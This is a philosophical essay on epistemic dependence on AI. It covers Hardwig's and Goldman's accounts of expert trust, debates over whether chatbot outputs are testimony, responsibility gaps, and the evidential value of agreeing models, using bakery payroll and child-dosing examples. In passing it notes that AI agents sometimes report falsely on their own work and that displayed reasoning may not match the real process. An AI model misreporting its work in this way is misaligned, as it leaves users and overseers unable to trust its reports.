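# Epistemic dependence on AI: access to knowledge and the supervision of AI work

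## What is epistemic dependence, and when does it extend to AI?

Epistemic dependence means believing something for reasons that someone or something else has and the believer lacks. Educated adults hold most of their beliefs about medicine, history and physics this way. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) developed the idea for laypeople and the human experts they trust. People now also get facts from AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, and they give those systems work to do.

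Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a chatbot how many years a business must keep its payroll records, and gets a number. The owner then asks an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, to write a program that calculates each baker's overtime pay. The program runs and the pay slips look plausible, but the owner can't read code and doesn't know the overtime rules in detail. If the program miscounts hours in weeks with a public holiday, nobody in the bakery will notice until an employee complains.

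Monday's answer may well be true, but the owner hasn't seen the regulation behind it or any exception for firms of a certain size. "Access to knowledge" can mean either getting true answers or being able to reach and inspect the grounds for them, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Someone who gets a good number in four seconds has little reason to open the regulation. That does no harm until the rule changes or an inspector asks where the number came from.

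Tuesday's program raises a worry about supervision, which means following, checking, correcting or stopping work that an AI system does on a person's behalf. Access does not guarantee supervision, since the owner has the whole program on their computer and can inspect every line, but still cannot supervise it. Supervision does not require full access either. An owner who works out two employees' pay by hand each month and compares the totals would catch many errors without understanding the code. So a remedy for one problem may not solve the other. For example, a chatbot that links every answer to its source helps with Monday's problem but not Tuesday's.

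### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, which raises the question of whether they are irrational.

Suppose that A has evidence for a proposition p, where evidence is roughly anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B's own belief in p is then rational. B's reasons are about A, though. They support the claim that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows the subject, but on Hardwig's account they are not evidence for p itself. He gives two grounds for this. First, the case for p gets no stronger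 when B finds out that A has evidence for it. Second, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who holds the evidence, since nobody can establish a truth just by asking what other people believe.

A need not be an expert. Hardwig would take a service station attendant's word that the oil is fine. But he is interested in cases where A is an expert, meaning someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. His definition requires that this inquiry make experts less likely to be wrong, not that their views be true.

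Faced with such an expert, a layperson can lack the evidence in four ways:

1. B has not done the inquiry.
2. B is not competent to do it, and perhaps never could be. Hardwig recalls a losing struggle with freshman calculus and doubts that any amount of effort would put him in possession of the evidence for relativity.
3. B cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is. Hardwig thinks he could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but not assess its methods.
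4. B may not even understand the evidence, or how it bears on the conclusion.

The bakery owner has only the first lack when it comes to the record-keeping rule, and could fix it by reading the regulation for ten minutes. For the overtime program, the owner has at least the first three, and fixing them would take more than an afternoon.

Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even when all four apply. In any complex culture, other people know far more that is relevant to a person's beliefs than that person could ever know alone. If a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence for it, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture's knowledge grew. Hardwig rejects the requirement because he finds this result paradoxical.

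From there Hardwig draws a stronger conclusion, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He calls intellectual independence a romantic ideal, though Kant made "think for oneself" a basic maxim for avoiding error, and a layperson who cannot check an expert may feel that the responsible course is to read up and then judge. A talented person could avoid depending on any given expert, but someone who tried to avoid depending on all of them would end up with crude, untested beliefs. Asking other experts about the first one only lengthens the chain of dependence, since B then relies on C's opinion of A. Laypeople may raise some good objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell which ones are good. Even a patient whose doctors disagree should not, in Hardwig's view, read a little about the problem and then make the diagnosis.

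Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on learning that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some nonrational basis. Alvin Goldman later replied that novices have more ways to tell better experts from worse ones than Hardwig suggests. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends part of the older ideal, arguing that intellectual autonomy remains appropriate for experts. This matters for AI because if several doctors all took their view from the same system, a patient who consulted them would hear fewer independent opinions than there were doctors.

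### The physics paper with 99 authors

Laypeople depend on experts, and Hardwig argues that experts also depend on one another. His main example is a particle physics article published in the early 1980s under 99 names. It reported how often a beam of high-energy light produced particles containing a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the physicists, described the work to him. The experiment belonged to a series costing perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The collaborators then split into five geographic groups and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

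No one person could have done this. Many of the 99 would not know how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made any revisions to theory the result called for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. A physicist working alone would also have wasted the effort, because Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years.

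Hardwig uses a chain of five people to ask whether anyone knows what the article reports. A knows one thing and B knows another. C draws a conclusion from what A knows, D combines C's conclusion with what B knows to arrive at p, and E takes p from D. None of them has all the evidence for p. Hardwig gives two possible answers and leaves the reader to choose. The first is that D and E know p vicariously, without having the evidence for p and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that no individual knows p but the community of all five does, so a member could say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". The second answer preserves the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it, but it implies that the knower is not always a person.

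### Is an expert's word evidence?

Those two options are strange largely because of Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for p. Almassi (2007) rejects that claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Almassi holds that when B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p, B thereby has evidence for p.

Almassi also finds the no-evidence thesis hard to reconcile with the rest of Hardwig's account, an argument Moretti restates in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Scientists get much of what they pass on from other scientists. If testimony never supplies evidence, then a physicist who repeats a colleague's result to a student has no evidence for it. But on Hardwig's account, the student's trust is rational because the student has good reason to think the physicist does have evidence. Hardwig's explanation therefore fails in the cases that he says pervade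 research, and dropping the no-evidence thesis avoids the problem.

Moretti adds an argument from probability. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and let K be the claim that the expert has evidence strong enough to support believing p. Treat one thing as evidence for another if learning the first should raise a person's confidence in the second, so that E is evidence for p when Pr(p | E) > Pr(p). Normally E raises the probability of K, and K raises the probability of p. That is not yet enough, since support of this kind does not always pass along a chain. A theorem that Tomoji Shogenji proved and William Roche generalized gives a sufficient extra condition: learning E must not lower confidence in p, either for someone who already knows that K is true or for someone who already knows that K is false. Moretti argues that ordinary expert statements in natural science and mathematics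 meet the condition. (He leaves out social science, where a famous economist's forecast of a market fall can help to cause one.)

In an invented example, a layperson gives K a probability of 0.2 before hearing the expert assert p, and 0.9 afterward. The layperson gives p a probability of 0.95 if K is true and 0.4 if K is false, whether or not the expert asserts p. Confidence in p then rises from 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51 to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, so it would be strange to say that the layperson had received no evidence.

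Hardwig anticipated this kind of objection in a footnote. Suppose A has evidence for p, a rival expert, C, has evidence against it, and B believes p only because A does. Hardwig says that only A's reasons, not B's, weigh against C's. He adds that one could construct cases in which B has good reason to trust A about p although no evidence for p exists. More importantly, he concedes that most of his conclusions don't require settling the dispute about the word "evidence". They need only the claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's, which holds either way.

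Almassi and Moretti seem to be right about the individual's evidence, and Hardwig about the community's. Moretti himself suggests reading the no-evidence thesis as a claim about what counts as evidence for a whole community, though he thinks this makes the thesis less interesting and leaves the internal tensions in place. On that reading, A's testimony gives B new evidence, but the community already has A's evidence and gains nothing when B hears of it. Likewise, a thousand people who repeat one chatbot's answer add only one source to the discussion, even if they all sincerely believe it.

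### Trust by default, or for a reason

Hardwig's formula requires B to have good reasons to think well of A. Philosophers of testimony, meaning any spoken or written telling from which a hearer may learn, disagree over whether hearers need even that. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think people may believe what others tell them unless something indicates that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects the standard objections to both views. One objection to reductionism is that a three-year-old who has had no chance to test a parent's reliability seems justified in believing the parent, as does a traveler who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and knows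 almost nothing about the stranger. An objection to non-reductionism is that a default right to believe would seem to cover the claims of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) summarizes Tyler Burge's defense of default trust, which rests on an a priori principle that all testimony carries some weight, at times enough for knowledge. Richard Foley argues from consistency that people who trust their own faculties have reason to extend some trust to others, whose faculties are much like theirs.

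The choice makes a practical difference with AI. Reid thought that God or nature had made human beings inclined to tell the truth, and Foley appeals to the similarity between human minds. Neither reason extends to a language model without further argument. A reductionist can treat an AI system like any other source and ask for its track record, preferably subject by subject, since a system that is excellent on filing deadlines may be poor on case law. The bakery owner can build such a record for questions whose answers later become known, but it is much harder to get one for the overtime program, where errors may never be discovered.

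### Putting an AI system in the expert's place

When A is a machine, the formula applies to B much as before. B still has not done the inquiry, may not be able to, and needs some reason to think that the source is better placed to know. The formula is harder to apply to A, because it requires A to have reasons and it is unclear that an AI system has any. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, starts from Hardwig's observation that nobody can master every subject and extends it to AI agents, which may in turn rely on other AI agents. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do, which makes it doubtful that a machine can testify at all. It leaves this dispute unresolved and takes the view that a system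 can yield justified outputs so long as it reliably tracks the truth, and that what matters for ethics and safety is the system's effect on people and on other agents.

Reliability is a reasonable requirement, but Hardwig's point about where chains end adds another, that grounds for the output exist. The chatbot's number for payroll records may trace back to a published regulation, in which case the grounds exist and a person could find them. The overtime program's grounds, if it has any, lie in the code and in whatever tests the agent ran, and possibly no human has looked at either. An invented citation has no grounds. All three can look alike to the user. Epistemic dependence in the full sense therefore extends to an AI system when grounds for its output exist in its sources or its own working, the user lacks those grounds, and the user has some reason to think that the output follows them.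 If the grounds are missing, the user may still be behaving sensibly, as Hardwig allows for someone misled by a convincing fraud, but there is no knowledge to depend on.

Longer chains also make his second solution harder to defend. In the physics collaboration, a few people who understood the data best drafted the article, and the team then met to debate the techniques of analysis. It is at least plausible that the group's members together held all the evidence. Marchal and colleagues warn of "diminished epistemic oversight", a state in which critical review of AI agents by human peers becomes obsolete. If agents carry out steps of an inquiry that no person has examined, then "we know that p" is true only if "we" includes the agents. A failure of supervision would then also deprive a whole field of access to that knowledge.

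### How many people use AI for information and work

Surveys from 2026 show that many Americans use AI chatbots, but most do not use them daily. About half of US adults say they use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The comparison is rough, because the question's wording changed and in 2024 Pew asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Searching for information is the most common use. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults use chatbots for this, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. About a quarter of Americans use a chatbot daily, and 4% use one almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

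Many people also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of respondents said they read the summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of six countries, found that weekly use of AI to get information had more than doubled in a year, to 24%, overtaking its use to make images, text and other media.

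Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, cites a national tracker's estimate that 45.2% of employed adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours.

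Workers' use of AI is more like the bakery's Monday example than its Tuesday one. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports from Gallup's second-quarter survey that, among people who use AI at work, 51% use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 16% each for coding assistance and automation. Frequent users are nearly three times as likely as infrequent ones to use AI for coding (22% against 8%), and the gap for automation is almost the same. If occasional users come to resemble today's frequent ones, more people will delegate work to AI that they cannot read themselves.

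None of these percentages measures dependence directly. Someone who asks a chatbot where to find a regulation and then reads the regulation has depended on the chatbot for very little. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) comes closest to showing a change in habits. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most report no change in mental effort. Less time searching could mean that people are taking answers without reading the sources, or that they are finding the same sources faster.

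## Is an AI answer testimony or an instrument reading?

Suppose a feverish child weighs 12 kg and needs a liquid medicine whose label sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The right dose is 180 mg, but a parent gives 270 mg. In one version, a doctor gave the parent that figure over the phone. In another, a faulty bathroom scale showed 18 kg and the parent multiplied correctly. In the last, the parent typed the medicine's name and the child's weight into a chatbot, which answered "270 mg".

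The overdose is the same each time, but the parent's position differs. A doctor who made the mistake has to answer for it, and the parent can demand an explanation. The parent also had good reason to believe the doctor's figure, because doctors train for years and face consequences when they are careless. If the scale was wrong, the parent might complain to the manufacturer but wouldn't blame the scale itself. The parent was entitled to believe the reading only because scales of that kind usually work and this one had shown no sign of a fault.

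Philosophers often describe this as the difference between trust and reliance. On an account that goes back to Annette Baier, trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. A person crossing a bridge relies on the bridge and trusts the engineers. If a chatbot's answer is testimony, the parent should ask whether the speaker is honest and competent, and who will take responsibility for a mistake. If it is more like an instrument reading, the parent should ask who tested the system, on what, and how often it was wrong.

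### How instruments earn reliance

Testing an instrument involves theory as well as counting its successes. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) describes how laboratories produce the standard second. No atomic clock keeps perfect time, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average of several and recalibrates any that drift, using theory about what might have caused it. Early water and mercury thermometers gave the same reading at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius but different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them against one another, again with the help of theory, and used the best ones to develop the next generation.

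The parent could do something similar at home by putting a 5 kg bag of rice on the scale. If the scale shows 7.5 kg, it is reading 50% too high, and the parent can correct for that at 12 kg too. One test is useful for other weights because a scale's errors tend to be regular. A correct chatbot answer about one medicine is much weaker evidence that its answer about the next will be correct.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa would play down the contrast between doctor and scale. He treats testimony as a kind of instrumental knowledge, since what matters in both cases is that the output reliably indicates the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general isn't reliable. Sosa could reply that his account only requires particular speakers to be reliable on particular subjects, which seems fair. But his account doesn't explain why the doctor owes the parent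 anything afterward, even if it explains why the parent was entitled to believe the doctor.

### Opaque systems and blind reliance

Scientists use results that they cannot check. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) describes a widely shared view of how they do this, which she calls the necessary trust view. On this view, scientists have to trust their colleagues not to fabricate data or steal ideas, and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to run. Hardwig defended a version of it in 1991. Training, documentation and peer review limit this trust, but each requires some trust in the people who carry it out.

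Instruments fit into this picture as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how a sequencing machine works can trust the engineers who do. Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement because they are opaque in a stronger sense, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, though often the person could learn them. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque when human nature makes it impossible for the person to know them all. Humphreys argues that the computations in many simulations are too fast and complex for any individual or group to follow, and Koskinen extends the point to machine learning.

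Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check, and they manage this dependence through trust in people who can answer for the work.
2. They may use an instrument they don't understand if someone who does understand it takes responsibility for it.
3. Nobody understands an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full, informed responsibility for it, and the system cannot take responsibility for itself.
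4. Reliance on such a system is therefore blind, in a way that the necessary trust view does not allow.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colorful patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A scientist would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could miss a subtler mistake. Similarly, a parent would query a dose of 27,000 mg, but 270 mg looks reasonable.

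One reply, from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, using validation, robustness checks, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen accepts that this describes what scientists do, but says it ignores responsibility. Another reply treats the scientist and the AI system as a single "extended" agent, for which the human is responsible. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human can notice when something goes wrong, which opacity often prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement, pointing out that people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that a researcher's private mental processes don't count as a justification in science. A scientific justification must be public so that others can examine it, and with an opaque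 system there may be none.

That answer also limits her argument. The label gives a public justification for the correct dose, which anyone can work through even if the process that produced the chatbot's number is opaque. Koskinen makes a similar exception for scientists who use AI only to suggest hypotheses and then justify them by other means. Her argument is strongest where the output is the only justification available, as when a model predicts from a scan how a patient will respond to a drug. Even there, "blind" seems too strong for reliance on a well-tested system, because its users have reasons to expect a good answer, although they have no one who understands the system well enough to take responsibility for its errors.

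### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make a more sweeping claim in *The Testimony Gap*, that machines cannot testify. They combine the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that an object is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity, and to defending the claim if challenged. Commitments also extend to action, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, hasn't really made the claim. If a machine cannot take on commitments, it cannot make the assertions that testimony requires.

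This leaves what they call a testimony gap. A machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it. They suggest that most people don't notice the gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine long before it reaches the user, as the manufacturer did for the bathroom scale.

Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell. But the parrot is acting as a measuring instrument. It hasn't described anything, and it can't give reasons if the listener disagrees. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

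The parrot also shows why "evidentially worthless" is an overstatement. If the squawks track red things, they are evidence of red things, whether or not anybody vouches for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady nearly concede this. They allow that a person might watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, but they say that person is then responsible for doing so. In the overdose case, this has the uncomfortable result that the parent is responsible for the 270 mg if no one else vouched for the chatbot and the parent relied on it because it had been right before.

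In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr argues that someone who makes a false assertion is answerable to the particular person who heard it. A doctor who tells a parent something false owes that parent an apology or an excuse, whatever a regulator may also demand. A chatbot can print "I apologize", but it is unclear who has apologized. Löhr argues against the view, held by many philosophers, that a chatbot is a proxy for its owner, who takes on its commitments. Without that view, either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no good vocabulary for what they do, or we need to broaden our concept of responsibility to include them. Löhr prefers to broaden it.

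The parent would seem to gain little from calling the chatbot responsible. A doctor's accountability is valuable partly because the doctor has something to lose. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a related point, that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it. A company's reputation may suffer when its chatbot gives a wrong dose, but that is a reason to hold the company responsible. Calling the chatbot responsible as well might give the company an excuse.

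### The case for machine testimony

Many people would find it odd to deny that a chatbot tells them things. Elizabeth Fricker, a philosopher of testimony, considers a traveler who learns that an airport announcement came from an automated system. She calls such announcements "fake testimony", but she doesn't think the discovery undermines the traveler's reason for believing the departure time, because the announcement passes on something known.

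Freiman and Miller propose a category for cases like this, quasi-testimony. They list four differences from human testimony: machines are not playful or imaginative, they can only address the contexts they were programmed for, they make different sorts of errors, and they have no moral worth. The first two are less convincing now than in 2020, because chatbots write jokes and move easily between subjects. The other two still matter here. Freiman and Miller note that a small error in a computer's input can cause a big mistake, and that automatic checks look for irregular data without testing whether the data make sense.

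Freiman (2024) develops the idea for chatbots in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. A person gains knowledge through "AI-testimony" when an AI system produces an output that states or implies a proposition, an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved, the person experiences it much like being told by a human, and the proposition is true. Freiman agrees that machines lack intentions, but points out that people can learn from a private diary whose author never meant anyone to read it.

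The definition describes the parent's experience well but does little to settle either question about the overdose. Since 270 mg was wrong, the parent didn't gain knowledge. The definition doesn't establish whether it was still reasonable to believe the figure. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible, but leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them.

Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, argues that AI can give testimony and that quasi-testimony is an unnecessary category. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the thesis that current chatbots make assertions, but they also find the objections weighty. Whether chatbots make assertions may depend on what assertion requires. In a talk titled *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Neri Marsili proposes that machine utterances satisfy different accounts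 of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

If the chatbot did testify, it testified falsely, and whether the parent was entitled to believe it depends on which general theory of testimony is right. A reductionist would want evidence that the chatbot is reliable about doses, while a non-reductionist might let the parent believe it by default. The non-reductionist result is worrying because the usual defenses of default trust appeal to facts about human speakers. Calling the output testimony also wouldn't solve Sparrow and Flenady's problem that no one can answer for it.

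### Treating a chatbot as if it were a speaker

Ian Bell (2026) thinks philosophers are spending too much effort on definitions. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, he complains that new concepts such as AI-testimony don't help to answer the questions people have, and can exclude relevant cases. Suppose a student generates several essays with different chatbots, picks one and hands it in. The professor spots the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. The text might not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition, because a human selected it.

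Bell instead models the AI system as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's conditions for analogies in science. The model and the target must share observable features, those features must produce or ground the property of interest in the model, and there must be no known difference that would break the connection in the target. For example, a patient choosing between two doctors should look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. These features bear on who is likely to be right, and AI systems have counterparts to them, so the same advice should apply to choosing between two chatbots.

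Bell takes his worked example from Amber Ross, who adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert to cover opaque AI. Deference requires, at a minimum, that neither humans nor transparent models have done the task at the scale in question, that transparent models can't practically do it, and that people can't explain the opaque model in the time available. Bell uses these conditions to illustrate his method and doesn't defend Ross's exact wording. But under them, the parent in the overdose case clearly should not have deferred to the chatbot, because a pocket calculator can multiply 12 by 15 and so the second condition fails.

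This gives more guidance than the definitions did, but only about what to believe. The analogy fails on who answers for the mistake, because it would assign responsibility to the chatbot, the doctor's counterpart. Bell himself lists differences that would block that inference: AI systems aren't sincere or insincere, aren't vulnerable to the consequences of their errors, and aren't fitting targets for resentment.

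### Treating it as a tool

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues classify language models as cognitive artifacts, objects that help people with tasks such as remembering, calculating or finding information. Navigation systems and online calendars are also cognitive artifacts. Language models are unusual among them because they can do so many different tasks and generate whole texts from very little input. On this view, their answers are not testimony, even though they look like it.

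The resemblance to human testimony can lead people to apply the wrong standard. People have some reason to believe a speaker who is fluent and confident, but a chatbot is fluent and confident even when it is wrong. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Someone who knew nothing about Leonardo would have had no reason to doubt it.

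On this view, the parent was entitled to believe the chatbot only to the extent that there was evidence of its accuracy on doses. That standard seems right, but it is harder to meet for a chatbot than for the scale. Heersmink and colleagues note that a model may be less reliable on subjects that its training data cover poorly, and users usually can't see the data. A pharmacist can say whether a particular dose is correct, and a machine learning researcher can say when models tend to invent things, but nobody can guarantee the chatbot's answers in general. Jumbly Grindrod calls this an "epistemic responsibility gap".

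### Can developers or deployers fill the gap?

If the chatbot can't take responsibility for the dose, Koskinen's argument implies that the company that built it can't take full responsibility either, and nor can the hospital or pharmacy that offered it to the parent, since none of them fully understands how the system arrives at its outputs. Sparrow and Flenady are less demanding. They think it may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has observed the machine to be reliable, and that relevant peers accept that person's word. The community can later withdraw its acceptance, as judges can revise a precedent, so they think the testimony gap can be "plastered over" but not permanently closed.

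Suppose a hospital offers parents a dosing assistant. It limits the system to 20 common medicines, tests it on thousands of cases with known answers, publishes the error rate, and names a pharmacist who is responsible for it. If the assistant gives a wrong dose, the hospital is accountable. Parents were entitled to believe the figure because the hospital had said the system was reliable, and the hospital's statement is ordinary human testimony. A developer that releases a general-purpose chatbot with a warning to check its answers has declined to vouch for any particular dose. A court might still order the developer to compensate a family harmed by a wrong dose, but that wouldn't mean anyone had good grounds for the answer beforehand.

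Responsibility is also hard to locate when several organizations are involved. One company may have trained the model, another may have supplied the drug database, and the hospital may have written the instructions. A contract can assign the blame to one of them, but that only helps the parent if that organization can check the system. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they could not have stood behind. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of AI-generated doses an hour would be in that position. The assistant's assurance that it has double-checked the dose is no substitute for an independent check, since AI agents sometimes report falsely on their own work.

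Even the careful hospital has vouched only for the system's overall performance. A doctor on the phone would have been thinking about this child, whereas nobody at the hospital considered whether 270 mg was right for a 12 kg patient. The scale's manufacturer never considered this child either, but nobody minds, because a scale that is accurate at 5 kg and 20 kg will almost certainly be accurate at 12. How far people can rely on a deployer's assurance therefore depends on whether the system's errors are regular enough for test results to predict its accuracy on untested cases. An easier option for doses is to have the chatbot ask for the child's weight and pass it to an ordinary calculator whose formula the pharmacist has read.

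## How can a non-expert tell whether to believe an AI answer?

Suppose the bakery owner asks a second chatbot the payroll question, and it answers six years where the first answered three. Both answers are clear and confident, and the owner knows no employment law. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) examines the human version of this problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. A default right to believe what speakers assert doesn't help here, because the owner can't believe both answers.

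Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts "blind". Goldman thought this too pessimistic, and listed five places where a novice might find reasons to prefer one expert to the other:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
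5. their track records

What a novice can do with this list depends on Goldman's distinction between esoteric statements, which the novice has no way to check, and exoteric ones, which the novice can check. A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only people with special training could tell whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street will know.

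A user who can't judge an AI answer can often find something close to it that they can judge. A bakery owner who can't judge the code of an overtime program can check one baker's pay for one week. The owner can also check some statements immediately by opening the regulation. This lets them confirm the length of time it gives, although they may still be unable to tell whether an exemption covers the bakery.

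### Fluent answers and visible reasoning

According to Goldman, an argument can help a novice in two ways. It helps directly when the novice sees that the premises are true and support the conclusion. It helps indirectly when the novice can't assess the premises but infers from the way an expert argues that the expert knows the subject. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival rebuts none of hers, Goldman counts that as a real but inconclusive sign that she knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

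A sign of this sort is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones do. Nearly all chatbot answers are fluent, so fluency gives the owner almost no evidence. Rebuttals have a similar weakness. Suppose the owner pastes the six-year answer into the first chatbot and gets back a polished refutation. That should make the owner doubt the six-year answer only if the chatbot would have had more trouble refuting a correct one. A human expert with no good reply might at least hesitate.

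Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to judge, whereas a chatbot blends its sources into one text and gives the user "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". They trace the problem to the way a language model picks each word from a probability distribution learned from text. In their view, nothing in that process separates a true continuation from a false one. They also argue that making models larger improves the wording without bringing the models any closer to the truth.

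The thesis describes the user's situation well but overgeneralizes about the models. A model that answers the questions it can get right and declines the rest must somehow distinguish the two, and in tests, models differ enormously in how often they decline. This difference is more useful to the owner than any feature of the prose, because an answer deserves more trust when it comes from a system that would probably have declined if it couldn't answer correctly.

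Many chatbots also display a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display can lead people to defer to the system. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking, so the system seems able to judge on a person's behalf. They say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, which also depends on whether people believe the system is more expert than they are. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment.

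Some medical studies suggest a risk, though they tested other kinds of explanation. In one, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay participants more likely to follow an automated aid's wrong advice (automation bias), while experienced physicians resisted it better.

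Lack and colleagues go too far in wanting to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. Their main concern is that the displayed reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. A mismatch undermines the indirect use of an argument, where the user treats the reasoning as a sign of competence, but it doesn't affect the direct use, where the user checks the argument itself. The parent in the overdose case could check a written-out multiplication against the label. If the chatbot wrote instead that it had weighed several clinical factors and settled on 270 mg, the parent would have nothing to check, and the reasoning should add almost nothing to their confidence.

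### When two models agree

The owner now tries a third chatbot, which also gives three years. Two of the three now agree, but Goldman shows that a majority can be worthless as evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, yet someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers.

A second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls a source that fails this condition a "non-discriminating reflector". Even if such a source follows the first in only 40% of cases, its agreement adds no support, because it is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right.

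Suppose the only possible answers are three years and six, and the owner initially thinks they are equally likely. Two models are each right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. When the first model answers three years, the odds in favor of three become 4 to 1, so the owner should be 80% confident in that answer. If the second model then agrees, the owner should multiply those odds by the chance that it would agree if the first were right, divided by the chance that it would agree if the first were wrong.

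| How the second model behaves | Chance it agrees if the first is right | Chance it agrees if the first is wrong | Odds after agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Copies half the time | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

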